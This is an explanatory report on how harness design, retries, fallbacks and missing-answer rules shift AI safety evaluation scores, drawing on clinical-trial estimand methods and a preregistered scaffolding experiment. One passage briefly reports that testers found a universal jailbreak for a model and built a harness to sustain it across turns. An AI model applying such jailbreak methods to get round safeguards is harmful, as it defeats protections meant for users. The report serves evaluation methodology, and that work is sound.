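# How harnesses, retries and fallbacks change AI safety evaluations, and what clinical trial reporting can teach

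## What an evaluation measures, and what surrounds the model

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and scores the output by a rule. Safety evaluations test, for example, whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether it relies on social stereotypes, or whether its protections hold against a determined attacker. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and governments and outside testers run their own evaluations. Most readers see only one percentage beside the model's name.

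In such a test, software writes the prompt, sends it to a server, repeats the request if it fails, runs the tools the model calls, ends the session and reads the answer. Evaluators call this software the harness, or the scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, interfaces, control logic, memory, retries and validators among its parts. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. How can a reader tell what changed a safety score, and would the rules that medicine developed for reporting clinical trials make this easier?

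Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the evaluation harness, which runs the whole test and adds up the scores, from the agent harness, which lets a model use tools and work through a task. Usage varies a little and both can alter a score, so this report uses "harness" alone to mean all the software around the model during a test.

### One test item, from prompt to percentage

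In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing framework, an evaluation combines a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. Inspect comes with a dataset of sample questions about what different people know. In one, Hannah and Noah enter a patio, where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The dataset also includes the expected answer, "pantry".

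Evaluators write a prompt around each test question, which may include instructions to reason step by step or to give the answer in a fixed form. The wording varies even for simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), a newsletter post by Florian Brand and JSD for the research group Epoch AI, compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One library's prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", two required a last line in the form "Answer:" plus a letter, and one contained a simple request for the letter. The default temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. These differences mattered little on this test. One open model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, and reruns of a single set-up varied about as much.

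The prompt then goes to a provider, the company whose servers run the model. For models with downloadable weights, an evaluator can often choose among several providers, and the choice can affect the results. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. One provider never received the correct setting for how hard the model should reason, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels of effort. Someone who saw only those three scores could wrongly conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

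The model that produces an answer, called the served model, can also differ from the one the evaluator requested. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, an experiment on six models, Gringras (2026) planned to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On one of the four safety benchmarks, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro produced all 2,000 answers meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro, and the analysis excludes them.

Calls also fail, returning an error, an empty answer or a refusal. The harness can then send the request again (a retry) or use a substitute (a fallback), such as another model, another provider or a looser rule for reading the answer. Someone has to decide how many retries to allow and how to treat an item that still has no answer. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI allowed three retries and then marked the item as failed, though for its public benchmark results it normally clears all errors before reporting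 a score. Inspect lets the evaluator set a tolerable share of errors, for instance 10% of the samples, and according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the samples that fail receive no score. A server outage therefore lowers the percentage score when unanswered items are marked as failed, but reduces the number of items scored when they are left out.

The question about the sweater needs only one reply, but an agent task such as repairing a program needs many. Between replies, the harness runs the model's commands, feeds back the results and trims the history when it grows too long. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness *h* as three procedures: *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees, *U* carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and *T* determines when the run ends. An agent is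 the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. The scorer gives the whole run a mark *Y* between 0 and 1, which applies to the pair, and the definition assigns no separate score to *m*.

The harness may make even decisions that appear to be the model's own. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied how much of the work the harness did. In the most automated version, the harness performed every critical step and the model filled in templates. In the least automated version, the model did everything, including submitting the results. In an intermediate version, the model's only important decision was whether to retry or skip after a fault. The most automated version produced the highest average scores and hid the differences between models.

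A run also needs a way to end. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's settings include separate limits on messages, turns, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time and cost. Whoever sets these limits decides how long a model can keep trying a task it has not completed.

The scorer then turns the output into a mark. It may be a fixed rule, a test program or a second model that acts as judge. Suppose the correct answer is "pantry" and the model replies that Hannah "will look in the pantry". An exact-match rule would reject this reply, but a rule that searches for the word would accept it. The Inspect example uses a judging model, which can accept either wording. On a multiple-choice test, the usual problem is a parse failure, where the scorer cannot extract an answer from the output. The evaluator may count the output as wrong, drop it or try another way of reading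 it. Gringras counted non-empty parse failures as incorrect, so an answer in the wrong form lowers the safety score on a safety test.

An evaluation's result also depends on what the scorer checks. When an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises checking whether the reservation exists in the database. But a strict check can fail a good solution. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy and "failed" the task as written, although its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

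Finally, an evaluator who runs each item several times can report the mean score, the share of items solved at least once, or the share solved every time. These figures diverge quickly as the number of runs grows. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators match the statistic to the purpose, using the mean to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

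### Two meanings of "contamination"

In most writing about AI tests, contamination means the model has had access to the questions. OpenAI's definition covers tasks, answers or close variants that appeared in the training data or that the model could find during the test, for instance by browsing the web. Contamination makes scores too high, and evaluators guard against it by keeping their questions private.

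Scaffolding contamination is a different fault. It occurs when a report attributes to the model a change in score that the harness caused. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent it, because the problem lies in the software and the write-up. It can raise or lower a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing as misattribution, because the score is published with the model's name but without the choices about context, tools, parsing, retries and stopping that helped produce it. Both faults can occur together, for example when the choice to include web search in the harness lets a model look up leaked answers.

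The scaffold's effect on scores varies widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch AI reported that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11%. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task. An evaluator who has not measured the effect has no good reason to assume it is large or absent.

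### Which harness a claim needs

A harness effect is an error only when someone attributes it to the wrong cause. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attacks, when the harness uses compaction to preserve the relevant context as a session grows long. It is correct to report a score for GPT-5.5 with compaction, but it would be a mistake to compare that score with a rival's result from a plainer harness and attribute the gap to the models.

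One objection is that separating models from harnesses is artificial, because people use them together. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment decisions, which depend on the performance of the whole agent, but reject it for comparisons between models. They observe that people read the same number as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent, and argue that only the last reading is well defined without further information. That seems right, and it means that evaluators have to choose the harness based on the claim they want to make.

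One of the three kinds of claim that OpenAI distinguishes is about a system's capability ceiling, or the most it can do. To test such a claim, the evaluator needs the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. Drawing out a model's capabilities is called elicitation, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless. When UK AISI raised the token budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the highest budget tested, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

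To claim that one model outperforms another, an evaluator should test both with the same tasks, scoring and budget, using either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses picked beforehand. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, does this. When it moved its tests to new software, it reported the move and retested models under the new set-up. One drawback of a shared harness is that it may lack a feature that one of the models needs. The International Network says that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same, while prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to see what each can do.

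When an evaluation tests safeguards, the filters and monitors around a model, the harness is one of the attacker's tools. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that kept the pattern in place across turns. If they had typed in simple prompts by hand, their results would have supported a much narrower claim.

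Much safety testing fits none of these headings. It measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters its users or discriminates between them. OpenAI leaves such questions unresolved in a footnote, and the International Network puts them outside the scope of its guidance. The natural choice for observing these tendencies is the harness in which people will use the model, since neither the most powerful harness nor the most uniform one is obviously right. But people use a popular model in a great many harnesses.

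### Terms from clinical trials

Clinical trials are disrupted too, when patients skip doses, switch drugs or drop out. Researchers who decide how to count these patients after seeing the results can choose the method that gives the most favorable answer. Medicine has detailed rules against this. NIST, the US standards agency, writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices in AI testing "are only beginning to emerge". Gringras, a physician, applied much of the vocabulary of clinical trials to AI safety tests.

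A clinical trial begins with a protocol, the written plan that researchers fix before they collect data. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug trials, asks for considerable detail in its guideline E6(R3). For example, where a trial relies on ordinary medical care, the protocol should describe who does the work, how, and under what circumstances. For an AI test, the equivalent details are the items, the prompt format, and how the model is queried and scored. Any departure from the plan, intended or not, is a protocol deviation.

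Preregistration means filing a dated protocol and analysis plan where others can check them later. Gringras used the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and published a table comparing the registered plan with what the study did. The International Network also calls preregistration best practice, but it only asks evaluators to document and approve their experiments before they start work on the model. It does not require them to let outsiders see the plan.

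In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers follow and analyse patients "irrespective of their compliance" with treatment, as ICH puts it. In a per-protocol analysis, they count only patients whose treatment went as planned. In AI safety tests, the two methods differ in how they treat parse failures, which are answers the scorer cannot read. Intention-to-treat scoring counts them as unsafe, while per-protocol scoring drops them. If 100 items produce 90 safe answers, 4 unsafe ones and 6 parse failures, the safety score is 90% under intention-to-treat and 96% (90 of 94) under per-protocol.

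An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Under guidance published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, researchers defining an estimand should consider "intercurrent events", which occur after treatment begins and disturb the measurement, such as a switch to another drug. A fallback to a substitute model is a similar event, so evaluators have to specify in the estimand whether the score applies to the model they requested or to the product, including any substitutions.

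An equivalence test checks whether a difference lies within a margin fixed in advance. A non-significant result in an ordinary test does not show that the difference is small, because a small or noisy study can miss a large one. Gringras set the margin at 2 percentage points in either direction, so a harness could count as equivalent to a plain call only if the data ruled out a larger effect.

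## How retries, fallbacks, limits and parsers change a score

When a call fails, a filter blocks a request or an answer arrives in the wrong format, the harness follows a rule that affects the score in a predictable way. Small invented examples show how large the effect can be and why evaluators have to decide beforehand what the score should measure. Drug regulators already have a framework for making that decision.

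### Retries

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability that it succeeds at least once, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that it succeeds on every attempt, written pass^k, is *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 3, pass@3 is 65.7% and pass^3 is 2.7%.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one working exploit. A company whose agent has to issue refunds correctly every time should look instead at pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reports that pass@4 scores on the agent benchmark tau2-bench were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than single-attempt scores.

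A harness can produce the higher figure even if nobody chose pass@k as the statistic. This happens if it checks each attempt and retries after a failure, and the report will still show one answer per task. Such retries are fair only if a real user would also be able to recognise success. A programming task, for example, may come with tests that the agent can run. But a harness that repeats an exam question until the answer matches the key uses information that no user would have.

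To estimate pass@*k*, evaluators usually run more than *k* attempts. If *s* of *N* attempts succeed, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate as 1 − C(*N* − *s*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. Putting the observed 30% success rate into the simple formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)³, or 65.7%. On average, this second method gives estimates that are too low.

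The pass@k formula misleads when the things it counts are not separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes code that applied it to the unit tests of a single submission, counting each test as an attempt. Two agents each submitted one program. The first program passed 4 of its 10 tests and received a pass@5 of 97.6%, while the second passed 2 of 5, the same proportion, and received 100%.

Retries after a refusal work the same way, and can make a model look less safe. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the harness allows up to three attempts in all, the model refuses every attempt with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Both figures are legitimate, 90% for a single request and 72.9% for someone who asks up to three times. A harness that treats refusals as technical errors and automatically retries the requests would report 72.9% as if it were the single-request refusal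 rate.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they often aren't, because some tasks are harder than others. If a model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but pass@3 falls from 65.7% to 46.8%, and pass^3 rises from 2.7% to 10.8%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that shared conditions, such as task difficulty or a common prompt template, raise the chance of succeeding every time and lower the chance of succeeding at least once, compared with independent attempts with the same average.

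The same logic applies to refusals. If the model always refuses half of the harmful requests and refuses the other half 80% of the time, the average refusal rate is again 90%, but only 75.6% of the requests are refused on all three attempts. If it always refuses the same 90% and never refuses the rest, the refusal rate stays at 90% with retries.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent and found systematic violations on long agent tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on one group of tasks, so it must have succeeded on all three attempts at each task or on none. Evaluators should therefore compute both statistics task by task, because an average success rate is not enough to determine either.

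Many harnesses retry only when a run yields nothing they can score. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with the files on a personal computer, reruns an item after a malformed or empty answer, a tool failure or a hard timeout, and lets a wrong answer stand. This is much better than retrying wrong answers, but it still affects the score if the model causes the malformed answers. Suppose that on every item a model answers correctly with probability 60%, wrongly with probability 20% and unreadably with probability 20%. With no retries it scores 60%. One retry raises the score to 72% and unlimited retries raise it to 75%, the same score it would get if the evaluator dropped the unreadable answers.

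When an agent acts on the world, a retry can also carry out the same action twice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, allowed a limited number of retries after transport and API errors but never automatically repeated an action with consequences.

### Fallbacks

A fallback mixes the results of two models. Suppose a safety filter diverts 20 of the 100 items in a test to a weaker model, as can happen with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first model solves 64 of the other 80 items, and the weaker model solves 8 of its 20, so the product's combined score is 72%. If the evaluator counts every diverted item as a failure, the score is 64%. If the evaluator drops the diverted items, the score is 64 out of 80, or 80%.

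Let *d* be the share of items diverted, *a* the first model's success rate on the items it keeps, and *b* the second model's success rate on the rest. The product's score is (1 − *d*)*a* + *db*. It becomes (1 − *d*)*a* if diversions count as failures, and *a* if they are dropped. A rival that never falls back and scores 75% would beat this product under the first two methods and lose to it under the third, so the ranking depends on how diversions are counted.

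The first model's score on the full test could be anywhere from 64%, if it would have solved none of the 20 diverted items, to 84%, if it would have solved all of them. It would be 80% only if the model solved 16 of the 20, the same rate as on the other items. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the filter did not pick the items at random. It might divert the hardest cyber tasks, or easy ones that contain alarming words.

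The 72% describes what an ordinary user can get from the product. Someone who steals the model's weights or defeats the filter uses the first model without a fallback. For a safety decision about that threat, the relevant figure is the first model's own score, which is unknown but lies between 64% and 84%.

Other harnesses call a second model only after the first has failed. If the two models fail independently, the combined success rate is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their individual success rates. Two models that each solve 30% of tasks would together solve 51%. Models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the real gain will usually be smaller.

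### Timeouts, token limits and unreadable answers

Some items have no score because the run timed out, used up its tokens or ended in output that the parser could not read. If *s* of *n* items succeed and *m* have no score, the success rate lies between *s*/*n*, which counts every missing item as a failure, and (*s* + *m*)/*n*, which counts every one as a success. The gap between these bounds is the share of missing items. Dropping the missing items gives *s*/(*n* − *m*), which always falls between the bounds but may not be close to the true rate.

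Dropping unfinished items is especially misleading when hard items go unfinished more often than easy ones. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard items. The model finishes all the easy ones and solves 45. It runs out of time on 20 of the hard ones and solves 9 of the 30 it finishes. Dropping the timeouts gives a score of 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. If the model would have solved the unfinished items at the same 30% rate as the hard items it finished, its score with enough time would be 60%. That score could be as low as 54% if it would have solved none of the unfinished items, or as high as 74% if it would have solved all of them.

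In this example the evaluator can correct the estimate to 60% by giving the easy and hard halves equal weight. Statisticians call such data missing at random, because among items with the same recorded features, the chance of losing an item does not depend on its result. Data are missing completely at random if the loss is unrelated to the item, as with a brief server outage. They are missing not at random if the loss depends on the unseen result, for example if the model timed out on exactly the hard items it could not solve. In that case the true score is 54%, and weighting does not correct the estimate.

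*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three patterns of missing data. It classes some safety refusals, along with server delays, as missing completely at random, but classes items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as missing not at random. The second treatment is more plausible for a safety test, where refusals depend on the item's content.

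Server failures can also bias the scores of long agent runs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), which tested coding agents on 25 puzzle games, points out that an agent in difficulty usually plays for longer and so has more chances to be interrupted. Replacing only the interrupted games would therefore discard a disproportionate number of bad runs. Instead, if one game failed and could not recover, the researchers discarded and reran the whole block of 25. This happened once, after a host reboot. In a follow-up, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), they applied the rule to five interrupted batches and blocks, including three in which a server container had started too slowly. Rerunning whole blocks is expensive, and it does not completely remove the bias, because a block with many long games is still more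 likely to be interrupted.

In practice, missing answers often matter very little. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations by AI, could not parse 209 of 6,840 responses, or 3.1%. With those responses dropped, one of its main rates was 39.0%, with bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared counting model judges' unreadable verdicts as positive, as negative or as absent. The choice moved the total error rate by less than 2 percentage points for five of seven models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two.

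But a low overall rate of missing answers can hide a high rate for some models. In *AMEL* (2026), which measured whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgments, 7.1% of 84,088 responses did not yield a yes or a no. The rate was 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. Claude and Qwen often gave conditional answers beginning with phrases like "This depends on". A comparison of DeepSeek with Qwen is therefore missing more than a quarter of Qwen's answers.

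The way an evaluator treats missing answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 items and leaves 10 without a mark, while model B solves 64 and leaves 2. A leads 66.7% to 65.3% if the evaluator drops the missing items, but B leads 64% to 60% if they count as failures. If every item had been marked, the result could have been anything from a 6-point lead for A to a 6-point lead for B.

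*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own limits, lost about 28% of the data in part of its experiment to API failures. That part measured how much an intervention reduced a failure rate in subjects where models were weak. The reduction was 72.9% when the researchers dropped missing cases and 55.5% when they counted them as incorrect. Weighting the remaining cases based on how likely they were to survive also gave 72.9%, but this method corrects only for differences that the recorded features can predict. Allowing the chance of a case going missing to depend moderately on its unseen result gave a range from 12.3% to 77.8%. The intervention probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

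Counting missing answers as failures is conservative on a test of safe behaviour, but on a test of dangerous capabilities it makes a model look safer. For example, a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a cyberattack gets a zero. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should pay at least as much attention to the upper bound, which counts missing answers as successes, as to the lower bound.

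A token limit also needs a reason, because the reason determines how to count the runs that hit it. If the product has the same limit, those runs are failures that users would experience too. If the evaluator set the limit only to save money, the unfinished runs are missing data. *From Evidence to Action* counts an agent as unsuccessful if it exhausts its own budget, but leaves infrastructure failures unscored. It also reports its coverage, the share of planned runs that were scored, which was 2,062 of 2,073 in its additional experiments.

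### The estimand framework

Clinical researchers face the same choices when a patient stops taking a drug or switches to another. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1), asks them to settle these choices before they design the trial. They start with the question, turn it into an estimand, and then choose a method of calculation, called the estimator, which produces the estimate.

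Under E9(R1), an estimand describes a treatment's effect by specifying the treatment and its comparator, the population of patients, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary that turns those measurements into a comparison, such as a difference in means. In a comparison of two AI products, the treatments would be the two combinations of model and harness. The population would be the test items, the variable would be the mark on each item, and the summary would be the difference in average marks.

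Researchers also have to consider intercurrent events, such as a switch to another drug, which changes what a measurement means, or a death, which can make the measurement impossible. ICH separates these events from missing data. If a patient switches cancer drugs, the researchers need to decide what they want to know about patients who switch. If the trial ends before a patient's outcome is known, they need a statistical method to handle the missing outcome. By this reasoning, an answer lost in a server crash is missing data, while a fallback to a second model is an intercurrent event.

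E9(R1) gives five strategies for intercurrent events. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, explain them using the example of a patient who scores 3 after one month, then stops treatment, and scores 5 after two months, when the trial measures its outcome.

Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers use the patient's value of 5 regardless of the event. Under the composite variable strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome, so they might give anyone who stops treatment a 0. Under the while on treatment strategy, they use the last value before the event, which is 3. Under the hypothetical strategy, they use the score the patient would have had without stopping. This is 9 in the example, but they have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. Under the principal stratum strategy, they study only patients who would not have stopped, which leaves this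 patient out.

### The five strategies applied to AI tests

The table applies each strategy to the fallback example and to a harness that detects failure and allows up to three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. In the retry example, the intercurrent event is needing a second attempt.

| Strategy | What the score includes | Fallback example | Retry example |
|---|---|---|---|
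| Treatment policy | The final answer, however the harness obtained it | 72% | 65.7% |
| Composite variable | The event as a failure | 64% | 30% |
| Hypothetical | The result if the event could not occur | Unknown, from 64% to 84% | 30% |
| While on treatment | Only output from before the event | 80% if diverted items leave nothing to score | 30% |
| Principal stratum | Only items on which the event would not occur | 80% | 100%, by construction |

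The 72% and 64% in the table have clear meanings. The 80% is also meaningful, but it applies to a smaller set of items. The retry column also shows that some strategies don't suit some events. Restricting the test to items that needed no second attempt leaves only those the model solved the first time, so the score is always 100%.

The mapping is loose in several places. Most basically, an estimand in E9(R1) is a treatment effect, which compares what would happen to the same patients under two treatments, while a single benchmark score involves no comparison. Kahan and colleagues note that other disciplines use "estimand" more broadly for any quantity a study aims to measure, and AI evaluators have to use this broader sense when they report one model's score.

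The terms for handling parse failures also vary in meaning. Gringras uses "intention-to-treat" for scoring that counts an unreadable answer as unsafe. In the terms of E9(R1), this is a composite variable strategy, because the treatment policy strategy requires an actual outcome and an unreadable answer does not supply one. The name is still defensible, because ICH accepts that a composite can carry out the intention-to-treat principle where the original measurement does not exist. If the model gave a clear answer that a person could read, however, the parser is at fault and the best remedy is to improve it.

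Per-protocol scoring is harder to defend as a measure of the model. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that the per-protocol effect is the effect if everybody had followed the protocol, although it is commonly mistaken for the effect among patients who did. An analysis of only the compliant patients can be biased. The same objection applies to the 80%, because it describes only the items that the filter let through. ICH also warns that an analysis of compliant patients may not correspond to any relevant estimand.

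Hernán and colleagues also criticise E9(R1), arguing that "while on treatment" is not an estimand because it specifies which data to use without defining what researchers are estimating. This criticism also applies to AI evaluations. If a one-line question is diverted before the first model answers, there is no earlier output to score, so the strategy amounts to dropping the item. In a long agent task, an evaluator could score the steps completed before the switch, but different runs would stop at different points, making their scores hard to compare.

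Their objection to principal strata applies less well to AI evaluations. A doctor cannot tell in advance which patients would stay on whichever of two drugs they were given, since each patient normally receives only one. An AI evaluator can give the same item to both products and see which diverts it. If the filter reads only the prompt and always makes the same decision for a given prompt, the evaluator can list every item that neither product diverts. If the filter is less predictable, the evaluator can use repeated runs to estimate each item's probability of diversion. This approach is still limited because users also send requests that are not among the tested items.

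The hypothetical strategy is also easier to use if the developer can switch the filter off. Kahan and colleagues advise researchers to state how the event would be prevented, because otherwise the hypothetical outcome is unclear. Preventing a fallback may take only one change of setting, and running the 20 diverted items on the first model would then replace the range from 64% to 84% with a measured score. An outside evaluator who cannot change the setting is in much the same position as a doctor who cannot prevent the event in a patient.

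Hernán and colleagues would rather begin with a full description of the treatment strategy, including the permitted reasons to stop or switch. If the protocol allows patients to stop because of serious side effects, a patient who does so has followed it. Similarly, in an AI test, a fallback that is part of the product under test would need no special treatment, while an unplanned substitution by a provider would be a departure from the plan. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, regard the two approaches as complementary and stress that E9(R1) gives people from different professions a common language. For AI tests, it seems better to start with the full description, because evaluators can specify the rules of a harness more completely than doctors can specify the course of a treatment. The five strategies remain useful as a checklist for events the description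 missed.

### Estimands in AI evaluation so far

Huang already applies these ideas to AI evaluation, asking what quantity a leaderboard score estimates and treating the model and harness together as the thing tested. Supporting a claim about the model alone would require testing each model with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. Huang's examples mostly concern the choice of tasks and who or what does the grading. Two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2% and 78.8% on the 500 tasks as published, but a reader might care more about a score that gives every software repository equal weight. On another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the grading, but GPT-4o ranked first when a model did.

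In its 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on a broader population of similar questions. This distinction settles the population attribute but not how to count a retry or a fallback, so two evaluators could agree on the questions and still report 72% and 80% for the same run.

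Studies that randomly assign people to work with or without AI come closest to using the medical terms as medicine does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the intention-to-treat effect as the effect of being offered the AI, whether or not people use it, and recommends reporting it together with the effect among those who use it. Participants in these studies can ignore their assignment, as patients can, so the medical definitions need little adjustment.

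In E9(R1), ICH suggests that researchers who use the treatment policy strategy also report how many patients in each group took additional medication. This advice, too, applies unchanged to a benchmark with fallbacks, where the equivalent is to publish the 72% with the number of items diverted and the number each model solved. With those counts, a reader can work out the 64%, the 80% and the range from 64% to 84% without access to the logs.

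## A preregistered experiment on scaffolds and safety scores

Gringras measured how much scaffolds change safety scores by testing every model with every scaffold, the kind of design Huang calls for. The revised version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, dated 1 October 2026, covers six models in four configurations on four benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers. The models answered largely the same items in every configuration, so easier questions cannot explain a change in score.

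Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and equivalence margin before collecting data. The plan listed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras added Mistral Large 2 after registration and the sycophancy benchmark in an addendum.

### The four configurations

In the baseline, a direct call, the model receives a standard system prompt and the benchmark item, and replies once.

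ReAct is a common agent design in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. Gringras's version allows up to five rounds. It gives the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the prompt, but no web access.

In the multi-agent configuration, one agent drafts an answer and a second, the critic, reviews it. Both agents use the same model, but the critic is prompted to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first agent may then revise its answer once.

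In map-reduce, one call breaks the item into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, while the final call receives both the answers and the original item. Companies use similar pipelines to process long or complicated requests.

### The four benchmarks

BBQ (800 items) tests for social stereotypes. An item might mention an old man and a young man and ask which was forgetful. If the passage gives no clue, the correct choice is that the answer can't be determined. Other passages contain the answer, and the model has to give it.

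TruthfulQA (817 items) asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, with one true option among several false ones.

The third benchmark combines 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. A model should answer the 375 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and refuse the 125 unsafe ones.

Each of the sycophancy benchmark's 500 items presents a user with strong opinions, then asks a question on which the user's view is obvious. The model scores a point only if it chooses an answer that conflicts with that view, so a perfect score would mean contradicting every user.

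A fixed rule extracted and marked the multiple-choice answers, which made up 80.7% of the total. Gemini 3 Flash judged the XSTest/OR-Bench responses after software had removed traces of the scaffold and the model's identity. Opus 4.6 checked a sample of 3,451 rows and agreed with the judge on 94.7% of them. In a smaller check, GPT-5.2's agreement with the original marks, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.93 on BBQ but only 0.49 on XSTest/OR-Bench.

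### Average effects

With direct calls, 75.9% of the answers were safe. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), at least partly because most workers never received the answer options.

Gringras also expresses this loss as a number needed to harm, a measure doctors use to describe side effects. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk, which here is 1/0.073, or about 14. For every 14 items, map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer than direct calls did.

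ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, or one additional unsafe answer per 133 items for ReAct and per 119 for the critic. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and from −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic. Both effects are statistically significant, so there probably is a small loss, but they also pass the equivalence test because both intervals lie within 2 points of zero. By the registered standard, the loss is too small to matter. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Neither scaffold would have passed with a margin of 1 point.

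### Opposite effects on different benchmarks

The table gives the change from a direct call in percentage points, using items with a score in both configurations.

| Benchmark | Safe with a direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

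Only four of these twelve effects pass the equivalence test: ReAct's on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and the critic's on XSTest/OR-Bench. The critic's average effect is small because it combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. A developer who read only the average could conclude that adding a critic makes no difference, even though it lowers the BBQ score by almost four times the equivalence margin.

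An "unsafe" answer also means different things on different benchmarks. On BBQ, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage was ambiguous. The critic made the models worse at questions they could have answered from the text, but it did not make them stereotype more in ambiguous cases, which many developers would consider the worse fault.

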